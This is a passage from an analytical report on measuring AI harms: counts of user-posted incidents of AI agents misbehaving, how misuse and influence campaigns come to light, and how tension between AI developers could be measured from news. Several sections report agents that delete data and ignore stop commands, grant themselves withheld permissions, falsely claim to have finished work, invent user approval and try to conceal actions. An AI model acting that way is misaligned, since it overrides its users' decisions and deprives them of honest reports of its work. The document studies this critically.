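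The most obvious explanation for the increase is that more agents were in use, and the researchers accept that this could be right. Between November and March, companies released a series of models that were better at working on their own. OpenClaw, a free program that lets people run a personal agent with access to their email and files, also appeared in November. A chatbot without access to anyone's files cannot delete them, so the spread of agents would produce more incidents even if every model became slightly more obedient. To separate the effect of wider use from that of worse behavior, the researchers would need to know how often agents had the opportunity to misbehave and did not, and only the companies have that information. Dividing by the number of related posts does not solve the problem, for the same reason that dividing by AI news did not work for the OECD.

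The comparison with related posts is more useful for checking whether posting habits changed. If people had simply begun to complain more about AI, complaints should have grown as fast as incidents, but they grew more slowly. The researchers also fitted a model to the daily incident counts, which grew by about 47% a month. After they adjusted for the volume of related and negative posts, their estimate still implies growth of about 27% a month. But the quality of the complaints may also have changed. A developer who sees that a clear screenshot of an agent's work log gets thousands of readers may post one instead of a vague complaint. The researchers acknowledge that this could account for some of the rise.

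One viral case, in which an agent deleted a user's emails and ignored commands to stop, produced 112 of the 895 posts, which the researchers merged into one incident. Their program grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days if the texts were at least somewhat alike. Finally, the researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts. They call this a manual review, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it.

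The researchers' review also contained mistakes. The program had grouped five posts about the coding service Replit, and the researchers split them into five incidents. By their own description, one was a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another was a follow-up to a second deletion, and a third was a round-up of several companies' agents. The first of these deletions also seems to be the one that *Fortune* covered in July 2025, three months before the study period began.

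A handful of such errors can't turn a small rise into a fivefold one. The program may also have made the opposite mistake, merging unrelated cases, more often in the later months, because false matches become more likely as similar reports accumulate. For example, it merged six users' reports that Claude had deleted their data, though the cases were unrelated. The review separated those six, but nobody reviewed groups of only two posts. Virality is therefore the weakest of the rival explanations.

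Some screenshots may be fake, since anyone can edit an image and a shocking conversation attracts attention. The researchers told Claude to reject jokes, advertising and implausible evidence, and they prefer links to shared chats, which a user cannot doctor. This should catch careless fakes, but a competent forger can make the evidence plausible, and the researchers admit that some may remain. They compare the Observatory to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. The authorities cannot vouch for each of those reports either, but a pattern across many can still be informative. This is a fair defence of the trend, since forgers would have had to produce several times as many fakes as before to explain it, but it doesn't show that any single striking case is real.

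Genuine screenshots can also mislead. In several of the published examples, the evidence that the AI meant to deceive is its "confession" after the user confronted it. A language model asked why it lied will often give a reason, whether or not the reason is true. The researchers similarly warn that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. They also concede that the most damaging cases, such as deleted databases, may have been plain incompetence.

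More of these events probably actually happened in March than in October, mostly because far more people had given agents access to their files and accounts. The posts can't show whether an agent was more likely to disobey on any given task.

### July's record and June's low

Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese article on the Observatory's August 28 update, gives the exact figures behind the summer's headlines. The Observatory counted 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, an increase of 94%. But the original paper reported 319 incidents in the 32 days to March 12, so July was not unusual compared with the spring.

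| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 to November 12, 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| February 9 to March 12, 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to August 7, 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The count nearly doubled in July because June was low. The 30 days to August 7, which overlap with July, set a record that was only 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. A difference of that size could easily be chance, so it would have been accurate to say in August that reports of AI misbehaviour had returned to March's level.

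A change of method could also have produced these swings, but there is little sign of one. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) defines an incident as the paper does, and the peak that the Observatory now gives for March fits the paper's average of 10.0 a day. But the news coverage does not mention which language model now does the scoring, and so many cases sit exactly on the threshold that a slightly more lenient model could add a lot of incidents.

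The fall between March and June is arguably more informative than the rise that followed, because people almost certainly did not halve their use of AI agents in the spring of 2026. Either the agents misbehaved about half as often for a few months, or users posted less of what they saw, or the Observatory's search caught less of it. The models may have improved, but the improvement would have had to disappear in July. A change in posting seems at least as likely. That summer's news about escaped agents, including the Hugging Face break-in, may have made users quicker to notice and share misbehaviour.

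Publicity for the Observatory is a less plausible explanation. The centre's report, launched in late March, claimed a fivefold increase in scheming-related incidents, and the claim spread to discussion sites such as SoylentNews (*Centre for Long-Term Resilience finds a 5x increase in scheming-related AI incidents*). If the publicity encouraged people to post their own cases, the effect had worn off by June.

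The running total is less clear than the monthly counts. Eastern Eye and The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) both report more than 1,600 incidents in 2026. Sina's headline gives the same figure, but its article puts the Observatory's total at 1,664 by August 9, and that total may include the last months of 2025. If it includes all 698 incidents from the paper, the Observatory found 966 in the following 150 days, or 6.4 a day. If it covers only 2026, the average for the year is 7.5 a day. Both averages are well below the peaks, so the year had two surges with a quieter period between them.

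Other outlets lost some of this when they repeated the story. *Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, states that the last two months had the highest frequency of incidents yet, which is hard to reconcile with June. It also reports that a growing share of cases had serious consequences, whereas The News International describes a growing share with more severe signs of deception. These claims are different, since an agent can deceive its user elaborately without doing any damage. The Russian article includes the centre's most important caveat, that the numbers also depend on how widely people use AI tools, how active they are online and how willing they are to report problems.

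### What the posts add

User posts are most useful as evidence that something can happen outside a laboratory. In Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, a Romanian account of the July figures, Shaffer Shane disputes the belief that covert misbehaviour occurs only in tests. The paper's examples support him. Agents gave themselves permissions their users had withheld, claimed to have finished work they had not done, and invented a user's approval. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that such behaviour happens outside tests, whatever the error rate in the rest of the list.

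Many of these events were too small or too technical for a newspaper. Eastern Eye describes an Australian gym member whose agent, apparently without the user's knowledge, removed somebody else from the waiting list for a popular class to get its user a place. The incident led to no injuries or lawsuits. Atherton counts 148 new entries of all kinds in the AI Incident Database across May, June and July, while the Observatory recorded 306 cases in July alone. The database's stricter rules would exclude many of those 306, but probably not all.

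Posts by users also miss some failures. Most of this year's cases came from software developers, who use agents heavily and are well represented on X. A nurse or a benefits officer who sees a similar failure may not recognise it, and if they do, confidentiality rules may prevent them from posting about it. More fundamentally, the method can only find deceptions that failed, because a user who is successfully deceived has nothing to screenshot. A fall in the count could therefore mean that agents had become more honest or better at hiding things.

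Since the posts don't come from journalists, they could serve as the second list that capture-recapture needs. But journalists read X and turn the most dramatic posts into news stories, so the estimated total would still tend to be too low.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR found 18 of them in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. For its own tests, METR has the full record of what the agent did, which is much better evidence than a screenshot. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence.

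METR's list is even less suitable for counting than the Observatory's. METR found more than 100 instances of cheating in its tests and included only the most interesting. Of the 24 cases from public documents, 21 come from reports that Anthropic published about its own models and three from OpenAI. This split reflects which company publishes such details more than whose models behave worst. X users, by contrast, post about any company's product without its permission, and have documented misbehaviour by agents from Google, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, none of which appears among METR's public sources.

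## How do misuse campaigns come to light?

Users complain publicly when AI agents disobey them, but scammers have every reason to keep quiet about chatbots that follow their instructions. Other people therefore have to notice the misuse, and each of them sees only part of it.

### Who notices first?

AI companies can discover misuse campaigns because they can read what their customers type. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ investigators who look for accounts that seem to be working together on fraud, hacking or propaganda. They close the accounts and publish reports about some of them. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) summarises one such report, on a network that ran a romance scam against men in Indonesia. The victims saw only a dating service on Telegram, but the network was using ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors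 and Indonesian workers, and to write status reports that gave each target a projected payout.

Social media platforms detect accounts that act together, whether or not an AI system wrote their posts. In 2024 Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts linked to Stoic, an Israeli marketing firm that OpenAI had also caught using its models, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Security firms detect attacks on their customers' computers, fact-checkers find fake pictures and recordings, and the police hear from victims. The OECD's entries for November 12, 2026 came from several of these sources. Police in Spain had arrested a hacker, American authorities had broken up a theft scheme that used deepfake video calls, and Polish journalists and fact-checkers had exposed AI-generated pictures of huge crowds at a march in Warsaw.

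It often takes several companies to uncover a whole campaign. Microsoft had already reported some websites of an Iranian propaganda campaign when OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts that were writing for those sites. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes how the same accounts wrote comments for more than a dozen fake people on X and one on Instagram. OpenAI shared what it knew, and Meta confirmed that the Instagram account was linked to Iran.

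Newspapers mostly pass on these discoveries. Nearly all the coverage of the two cases traced below repeats what OpenAI or Anthropic had published, often on the same day, so ten articles may all rely on one source. Journalists do find misuse themselves when the false content is public, as in Poland, or in Kosovo, where the local press reported the election videos that Atherton later collected.

Reporters and researchers can also check and extend a company's findings. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that the company had closed Russian accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel. Reporters at Fortune (2026) contacted one of the institute's listed authors, who had not known the website was using her name. Other listed experts had died before the institute existed.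 An archive of old web pages showed that the site had published nothing before October 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* adds that the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

All of these checks used public information or a simple enquiry, so anyone could have made them before August, but few people had a reason to until OpenAI's announcement. The institute still insists that it is a legitimate think tank.

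### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of October 2026

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence operations, attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who hide their identity. The Russian operation, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, ran a fake think tank for Latin America called the Social Research Center. Its local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, invented seven Western journalists and offered articles under their names to real news sites.

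Parts of both had been public for months. The dates below come from NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* and 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian newspaper article based on NBC News reporting.

| Date | What the public could see |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | A news site publishes the first known article by one of the invented journalists |
| March 2026 | A TikTok video falsely claims that Ecuador's government is recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine. The Russian operators spread fake recordings of a Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians |
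| May 2026 | In a fake recording, an employee of Bolivia's state water company says that the government is about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denies it |
| October 8, 2026 | OpenAI publishes its report, and news organisations around the world cover it the same day |

Fact-checkers and officials in Latin America therefore caught several of the fakes long before OpenAI's report. But someone who debunked the recording in La Paz had no obvious way to connect it with a video about Ecuador, or either of them with a think tank. OpenAI could connect them because it could see what the same group of accounts had asked ChatGPT to do. In Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, likewise said of an earlier Chinese campaign that the company could not have linked the operators' tweets to their web articles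 without seeing how they used AI.

Outsiders had a better chance of detecting the Iranian operation, because a suspicious editor might have found evidence linking one of its invented journalists to Iran in a few minutes. The journalist, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelance writer. But according to screenshots that OpenAI provided, Instagram listed the Hoskins account as based in Iran, and X showed that it connected through an app for West Asia.

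Only OpenAI could see the operators' internal reports. The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write these reports for their superiors. Some discussed salaries, hiring and dismissals, which persuaded OpenAI that the operators probably controlled the Social Research Center rather than just watching or working for it.

Reports of this kind can be unreliable because people write them to impress their bosses. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had no part in them. OpenAI could not corroborate all of the operators' other claims. Its best evidence about the campaign was therefore partly false, and outside sources had to show which parts were true.

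The operators claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet Extra had reported one such event at a school, according to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A Polish news report about the event then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. This press coverage later helped OpenAI confirm that the story had spread.

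An incident database may record all this under a single date. On June 10, 2026, OpenAI reported on Chinese campaigns about American AI policy. The AI Incident Database recorded them as incident 1580, and the incident date in Atherton's list is the day OpenAI published. If editors treat Bogus Bylines the same way, its incident date will be October 8, 2026, fifteen months after its first known article. The Bolivian recording could also get its own entry, since it was news in May, and readers would then need to notice that the two entries describe one campaign.

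### The espionage campaign of 2025

The cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 left much less for outsiders to find. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the first suspicious activity to mid-September. The company published its findings on November 13, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025) appeared the same day. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology, finance and chemical companies.

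SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that Claude Code had carried out 80–90% of the work in a campaign against some thirty organisations. The article drew on Anthropic's 13-page report and early reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Only Anthropic could have produced the figure, because estimating it requires a record of what the humans typed and what Claude then did. A target with good security staff could have detected an intruder in September, but it would not have known that the same attackers were trying to break into the other organisations.

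A monitor that relied on the news therefore had nothing to record for about two months. Malpedia, a library of malware research run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, lists Anthropic's report under its publication date, November 13, so anyone who used the library to chart attacks would date this one two months too late.

### Who was behind it?

To attribute a campaign, investigators have to establish which accounts belong together, where their users are, and who is paying them. Account activity is good evidence of which accounts are linked and often fair evidence of where the users are, but it seldom proves who is paying them.

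The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the accounts behind the Burke Institute logged in through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Investigators therefore also look at users' habits. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes accounts whose activity followed business hours in mainland China. This pattern doesn't prove that the users were there, because many people outside China share its time zone and people elsewhere can work at night.

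The Dark Clark operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. Politology is widely seen as a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, and the operators may have worked for it, wanted to work for it, or competed with it. OpenAI did not name any Russian agency as the sponsor. It thought the Iranian accounts probably belonged to a hired commercial firm, but it could not identify the firm.

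These doubts tend to disappear as a story spreads. NDTV presented the two operations as examples of how "state actors" exploit AI tools, although OpenAI had not tied either one to a state body. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described the accounts as "likely originating from China", but its headline omitted "likely", as did the title in the AI Incident Database. The difference matters when counting accusations between states, because an accusation against a marketing firm in Shanghai is not an accusation against the Chinese government.

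SecureWorld reports that Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the espionage campaign. This is much firmer than what OpenAI said about either operation in October. But outsiders have to take most of Anthropic's attribution on trust, because Anthropic owns the account records that could support it.

### How far did a campaign reach?

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before joining the company. It has six categories:

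| Category | How far the content spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into the mainstream press |
| 5 | To politicians or other prominent people, who respond to it or repeat it |
| 6 | To a policy change, violence or some other concrete action |

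None of the five operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report got beyond category 2. Dark Clark was the first to reach category 5. CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* reports that the Iranian operation was rated 4 for its articles and 2 for its social media comments.

The scale is useful because outsiders can check most of it, such as whether a newspaper printed a story or a politician mentioned it. But it measures how far content travelled, and nobody knows how many people believed it. A single remark by a politician can put a campaign in category 5, presumably whether the politician fell for a fake or exposed it.

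The number of fake articles is an even weaker measure of a campaign's impact. OpenAI found almost 100 for Bogus Bylines, including reprints, or six or seven a month. They appeared in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, and few drew many comments. OpenAI rated Dark Clark as having more impact, although generating fakes was only a small part of its ChatGPT use.

Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* describes a campaign linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel. ChatGPT wrote seven posts in response to a single prompt, and six accounts then published them on X. The posts got between 57 and more than 150,000 views each. The accounts had between 827 and more than 600,000 followers, which probably explains most of the difference. A monitor that counted posts would give them all equal weight.

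Nimmo pointed out early on that AI makes it easier for propagandists to produce and translate material, but that they still have to get it in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). Counting views is better than counting posts, but it also has problems. One deepfake network in the OECD's list, which targeted Canadians but was probably based outside Canada, had more than 22 million views on over 3,000 videos, or around 7,000 per video. Some viewers may have watched dozens of the videos, and others may have scrolled past after a second.

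The people running a campaign are an even less reliable source on its success. OpenAI could not verify the Indonesian scammers' claim that they took in thousands of dollars a day. Internal reports from the October operations used misleading calculations to inflate the operations' impact, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. Investigators can also be misled. OpenAI lowered its rating of an earlier Russian campaign in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), after VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and independent researchers showed that the campaign's supposed partnerships with media outlets were probably invented.

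### Three attempts to count misuse

Mengesha and colleagues' monitoring framework compares how fast a harm grows with how fast the opportunities for it grow. For misuse, the opportunities are attempted attacks, which are hard to count because attackers don't disclose them and targets rarely report the ones that fail. The researchers still tried the framework on three cases.

| | Matches in the AI Incident Database | Other evidence of harm | Measure of exposure | Result |
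|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms | 1, then 2 | Data breaches fell from 117 to 50 at large firms, but rose from 927 to 1,300 in the whole sector | Number of attacks: unknown | Unclassifiable |
| Deepfake investment scams in the US | 13, then 21 | Complaints about all investment fraud rose from 48,000 to 73,000 | Number of attempted scams: unknown | Unclassifiable |
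| Voice-clone fraud in the US | 11, then 101 | Losses to all impostor scams rose by 9% | 257 million adults with a phone: flat | Escalating |

The breach figures come from a yearly report by the telecoms company Verizon, which collects cases from the police, forensic firms and insurers. The researchers regard the fall at large firms as noise, partly because the size of most breached firms was unknown. Verizon also records few failed attacks, probably because firms deal with those themselves. Of the incidents it recorded at large financial firms, 87% in the first year and 96% in the second were successful breaches.

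No source recorded which of the attackers had used AI. The researchers assumed that practically all sophisticated attackers had, which is reasonable but turns a question about AI into one about cyberattacks in general. Whether the espionage campaign falls in the second year, which ended on October 31, 2025, also depends on the date used, because the attack took place before that year ended but Anthropic reported it afterwards.

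For the investment scams, the evidence of harm is better but still extremely vague. In 2025, about 4,400 of the 73,000 complaints to the FBI mentioned AI, but about 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. AI may therefore have played a part in anywhere from 6% to 85% of the complaints. Most victims also never complain. In older surveys, 4.8% of consumer fraud victims reported it to an official body or a Better Business Bureau, which would mean about 20 victims for every complaint. The number of victims in 2025 could be anywhere from 4,400 to about 1.2 million, depending on which complaints are counted and whether unreported cases are included.

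Mengesha and colleagues suspected that attempted scams had grown faster than successful ones, perhaps because people were learning to recognise them, but they abstained because they could not quantify this. In another version of the calculation, they used all American adults with internet access as the exposed group, whose size barely changes from year to year, and the same scams came out as "escalating".

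The result for voice cloning depends on the same kind of denominator. Almost every American adult has a phone, so dividing by the number of phone owners leaves the trend in harm unchanged. The researchers call this measure rather weak and say the number of people fraudsters targeted would be more informative. The harm figures are also inconsistent. Database matches rose ninefold between 2022–2023 and 2024–2025, while losses to impostor scams of every kind rose by only 9% from 2023 to 2024. Fraudsters may have switched from ordinary calls to cloned voices, or journalists may have become more likely to mention AI when reporting such calls. The evidence fits both explanations, so "escalating" is a poor summary of it.

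### What the companies leave out

Database editors often have to presume that AI was involved. Of the 27 scam entries in Atherton's list for May to July 2026, at least 14 have "purported" or "purportedly" in the title. A victim who hears what seems to be their daughter's voice on the phone cannot tell whether it came from software or a good mimic, and a recording of the call seldom survives.

AI companies have firmer evidence, but they publish only some of it. Mengesha and colleagues cite data that Anthropic shared with Verizon on 793 malicious users or groups, all confirmed between March 2025 and February 2026. Few of these can have appeared individually in public reports. The format of the reports also changes. Malpedia lists one group under Anthropic's report of November 2025 and 37 under its misuse report of September 2026. A count of reports would show no change between the two and a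 count of groups would show a 37-fold increase, but neither would measure how much misuse had grown.

OpenAI likewise did not disclose how many accounts were behind the operations in October. No company can see what happens on its competitors' systems. The Stop News operators tried to use other companies' tools to make videos for YouTube, so OpenAI's records covered only part of their work.

Companies also have their own interests. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign that criticised the construction of data centres in the United States, which OpenAI needs for its business. The company benefits if the public associates such criticism with China. To its credit, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of the campaign spreading meaningfully beyond the campaign's own accounts. But OpenAI might have given less attention to a similar campaign in favour of data centres,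 and outsiders could not know.

### When the accusation is wrong

Security companies often copy web addresses from published threat reports into lists of sites that their products block, so a mistaken accusation can do damage before anyone has checked it. Incident 1587 in the AI Incident Database appears to be an example. According to its title, a threat report that the security firm Koi Security prepared with AI's help allegedly led to MeetingTV domains being blocked. The incident is dated December 31, 2025, and the editors added the entry at least four months later.

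This entry is an allegation too, and Koi Security may have had good grounds for its warning. Atherton groups it with ten others under AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Anyone who counted all eleven as attacks would include an alleged mistake by a defender.

Even an accurate report can hurt bystanders. The Social Research Center's employees seem to have done their research in good faith, but their CVs now list an employer reported as part of a Russian influence operation. Inaccurate reports are also hard to retract. OpenAI could correct its rating of Stop News on its own website, but a firm blocklisted by mistake may have to persuade every company that copied the list to remove it.

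## How can tension between AI developers be measured from the news?

When a company or government accuses a foreign rival of misusing AI, the accusation is both a report of misuse and an event in their relations. On September 8, 2026, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American AI models on an industrial scale, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. The agencies were objecting to *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. China rejected the accusation the next day.

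Incident monitors record disputes between AI rivals only by accident. The OECD monitor's entry on the alleged supply of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek has labels for the type of harm and who might suffer it, but none for who acted against whom. Tracking whether AI rivals are becoming more hostile requires a different kind of record.

### What counts as tension?

Rivals can compete fiercely without hostility, so an analyst has to decide where ordinary competition ends and tension begins. In the examples below, tension means hostile or distrustful words and acts.

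| Subject | Ordinary competition | Tension |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A company builds a product similar to a rival's | A company accuses a rival of extracting its model's abilities through fake accounts |
| Hiring | A company offers a rival's researchers more money | The rival alleges that the researchers took secrets with them |
| Courts | Two companies ask a court to interpret a contract | One developer sues another for theft |
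| Trade | A government subsidises its own chipmakers | A government cuts off a rival's chips, or the rival threatens to retaliate |
| Safety | A company changes its own safety policy | A company breaks a safety agreement with a rival |
| Speed | A company releases a model soon after a rival does | A developer or government vows to match a rival's pace whatever the risk |

A company that hires away half of a rival's research team may well intend to hurt it, but news reports seldom show intent, so a public complaint is a more practical test. Some lawsuits against AI developers don't count as tension between them. For example, the advocacy groups that sued five AI companies in November 2026 were critics of those companies, not competitors.

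Analysts should also separate tension between companies from tension between states, although one can turn into the other. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025 and that Anthropic accused three Chinese labs in February 2026. Anthropic alleged that the labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* adds that Anthropic later reported attacks from seven China-based labs. Those complaints came from companies, but the September advisory came from the American government and added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions, and China's commerce ministry claimed that the US had itself "extensively distilled Chinese models".

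A single count of "AI tension" would give Anthropic's complaint and Bessent's threat the same weight. Separate counts over time for companies and states would let a reader see the dispute move from one to the other.

### Counting the share of articles

Economists have a well-tested way to turn newspaper coverage into an index of international danger. In *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, Caldara and Iacoviello (2022) search ten American, British and Canadian newspapers, which together publish about 30,000 articles a month. An article counts if it matches any of eight searches. Five look for threats, for example by finding a word like "war" or "conflict" within two words of "threat", "warn" or "risk". The other three look for acts, such as the start of a war or a terrorist attack.

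A match does not count if the article also contains a word that often signals a false positive, such as "movie", "anniversary" or "sport". The researchers then divide the matches by all articles and scale the result so that the average for 1985 to 2019 is 100:

**index = 100 × share of matching articles this month / average share from 1985 to 2019**

Suppose 2% of articles match on average. If 900 of 30,000 match this month, the share is 3% and the index is 150. Dividing by the total number of articles keeps the index from rising just because newspapers publish more.

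Caldara and Iacoviello checked the index against human readers. Their team read and coded more than 7,000 articles, and an index based on this reading had a year-to-year correlation of 0.93 with the automatic one. (A correlation of 1 means that two series move together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.) The team also scored the headlines on 44,000 front pages of the *New York Times*, from 0 for no geopolitical tension to 5 for a banner headline about it, and these scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the automatic index. Separate indices for the ten newspapers were also highly consistent with one another.

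This is strong evidence that the index measures what newspapers say about danger. It is harder to establish whether newspapers describe the danger correctly. Over the whole period since 1900, the index closely tracks worldwide deaths from conflict (a correlation of 0.82), but the relationship weakens after the 1950s. The index's average stayed higher after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the researchers cannot say how much of the increase reflected greater danger and how much reflected greater fear. They also warn that the index may miss developments that take years to unfold, which could seriously limit its use for tracking a technological rivalry.

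"Measuring Geopolitical Risk" uses separate indices for threats and acts. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the threat index surged although no war followed. A monitor of AI tension would need to separate the two as well, because a promise to retaliate is very different from an actual embargo.

### Could the same method work for AI?

The existing index would miss many AI disputes. Its search for military build-ups can find an article about chip controls, but only if the article contains both a word such as "military" or "weapon" and one such as "sanction" or "embargo". The index also excludes articles containing the word "trial", so it would miss much of the coverage of a court case between two developers.

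New search terms would fix these problems, but the vocabulary keeps changing. In September 2026 the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). A search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" could therefore miss some American government statements and make tension appear to fall. Caldara and Iacoviello last changed their search terms in 2021.

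A keyword search can also count articles about efforts to end hostility as signs of hostility. The results of Caldara and Iacoviello's search for nuclear threats peaked in August 1963, during negotiations on a nuclear ban. An agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command could likewise raise an AI tension index, because articles about it would mention AI, nuclear weapons and risk.

No index of AI rivalry is as established as the geopolitical risk index. The closest equivalent is *Mainframes*, a one-off study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. *Mainframes* searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, *Foreign Affairs* and the military news site Defense One for language that described AI as a competition, such as "arms race" or "Sputnik moment". The number of articles with such language grew, but their share of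 all AI articles peaked in 2015, so a journalist could accurately have reported either trend. The study describes its findings as provisional, and its coverage ends three years before ChatGPT's release.

### Coding who did what to whom

Event data can distinguish a threat from an agreement, because each record has an actor, an action and a target. Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) describe a sentence in which the US secretary of state complains about Russia's support for Syria's president. The software records the American government as the actor, "disapprove" as the action and the Russian government as the target.

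The standard list of actions is CAMEO, short for Conflict and Mediation Event Observations, which has 20 broad categories with finer codes below them. The *Goldstein scale* gives each type of action a number from −10 for the most hostile to +10 for the most cooperative. The best-known database of this kind, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone (GDELT), automatically processes news from around the world. GDELT gives all events with the same code the same score, so a minor sanction can score the same as a severe one.

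Coders also have to decide whether something has happened yet. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an activist's hunger strike. A sentence containing the words "hunger strike" should be coded "threaten" if the activist announces the strike, "protest" if the strike takes place, and "yield", which counts as cooperation, if the activist ends it after negotiations. An export control would likewise need different codes when a government threatens it, publishes it and later relaxes it.

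*MDAF* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to code official statements about China by the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Each record shows whether the government expressed an intention, was planning something, was about to act, was acting or had finished. It also separates verbal from material conflict and, unlike GDELT, includes the government's stated reason.

These schemes suit states better than companies. CAMEO focuses on political conflict, so an analyst would probably have to invent codes for a hiring raid or a broken safety agreement. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers could develop similar frameworks for dealings between businesses.

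### How accurate are event datasets?

Wang and colleagues compared several protest datasets and found little agreement. Across Latin America, the correlation between GDELT and ICEWS, a similar system maintained by the defence company Lockheed Martin, averaged only 0.317. Each correlated even less with a hand-coded dataset (0.222 for GDELT and 0.229 for ICEWS). Agreement was better for weekly or monthly totals and during large surges, such as the Venezuelan protests of early 2014.

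The researchers also followed GDELT's links to the original articles. After they removed duplicates, old events and misclassified stories, only 21% of the working links led to a real protest. About 80% of the ICEWS events that passed a keyword filter were protests. Predictive Heuristics' earlier *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison* (2013) similarly estimated the accuracy of ICEWS at about 75% and found many false positives in GDELT. Wang and colleagues found similar problems in the other categories, although protests may be harder to code than formal acts by governments.

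Datasets can differ even when they use the same coding scheme. *Creating a Real-Time, Reproducible Event Dataset* (2016) compares ICEWS with a newer system called Phoenix. The two systems produced similar numbers of events overall, but their daily totals had a correlation of 0.31, or 0.49 when days with fewer than 1,000 events were excluded. *Comparing Conflict Data* (2019), a review by ACLED, which collects conflict data itself, attributes large differences between datasets to their rules on scope, coding and sources.

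Growth in the volume of news is another source of error. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) points out that more stories bring more false positives and duplicates, even if the number of real events stays the same. GDELT records how many times the media mention an event, but *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net* (2022), which uses GDELT data, counts each event once, however often it is mentioned. This doesn't prevent double counting when an article about last month's sanctions creates a new record, which Wang and colleagues found to be a common source of duplicates.

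### What language models have changed

Language models can apply a written codebook without special training, which makes it much easier to design a coding scheme for a new subject such as AI. He et al. tested four small open models on 1,033 examples with known answers and scored them by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall, weights every category equally and has a maximum of 1.

| Task | Category names only | Detailed codebook |
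|---|---|---|
| Cooperation or conflict | 0.893 | 0.914 |
| Verbal or material, cooperation or conflict | 0.597 | 0.808 |
| One of 15 kinds of action | 0.457 | 0.633 |

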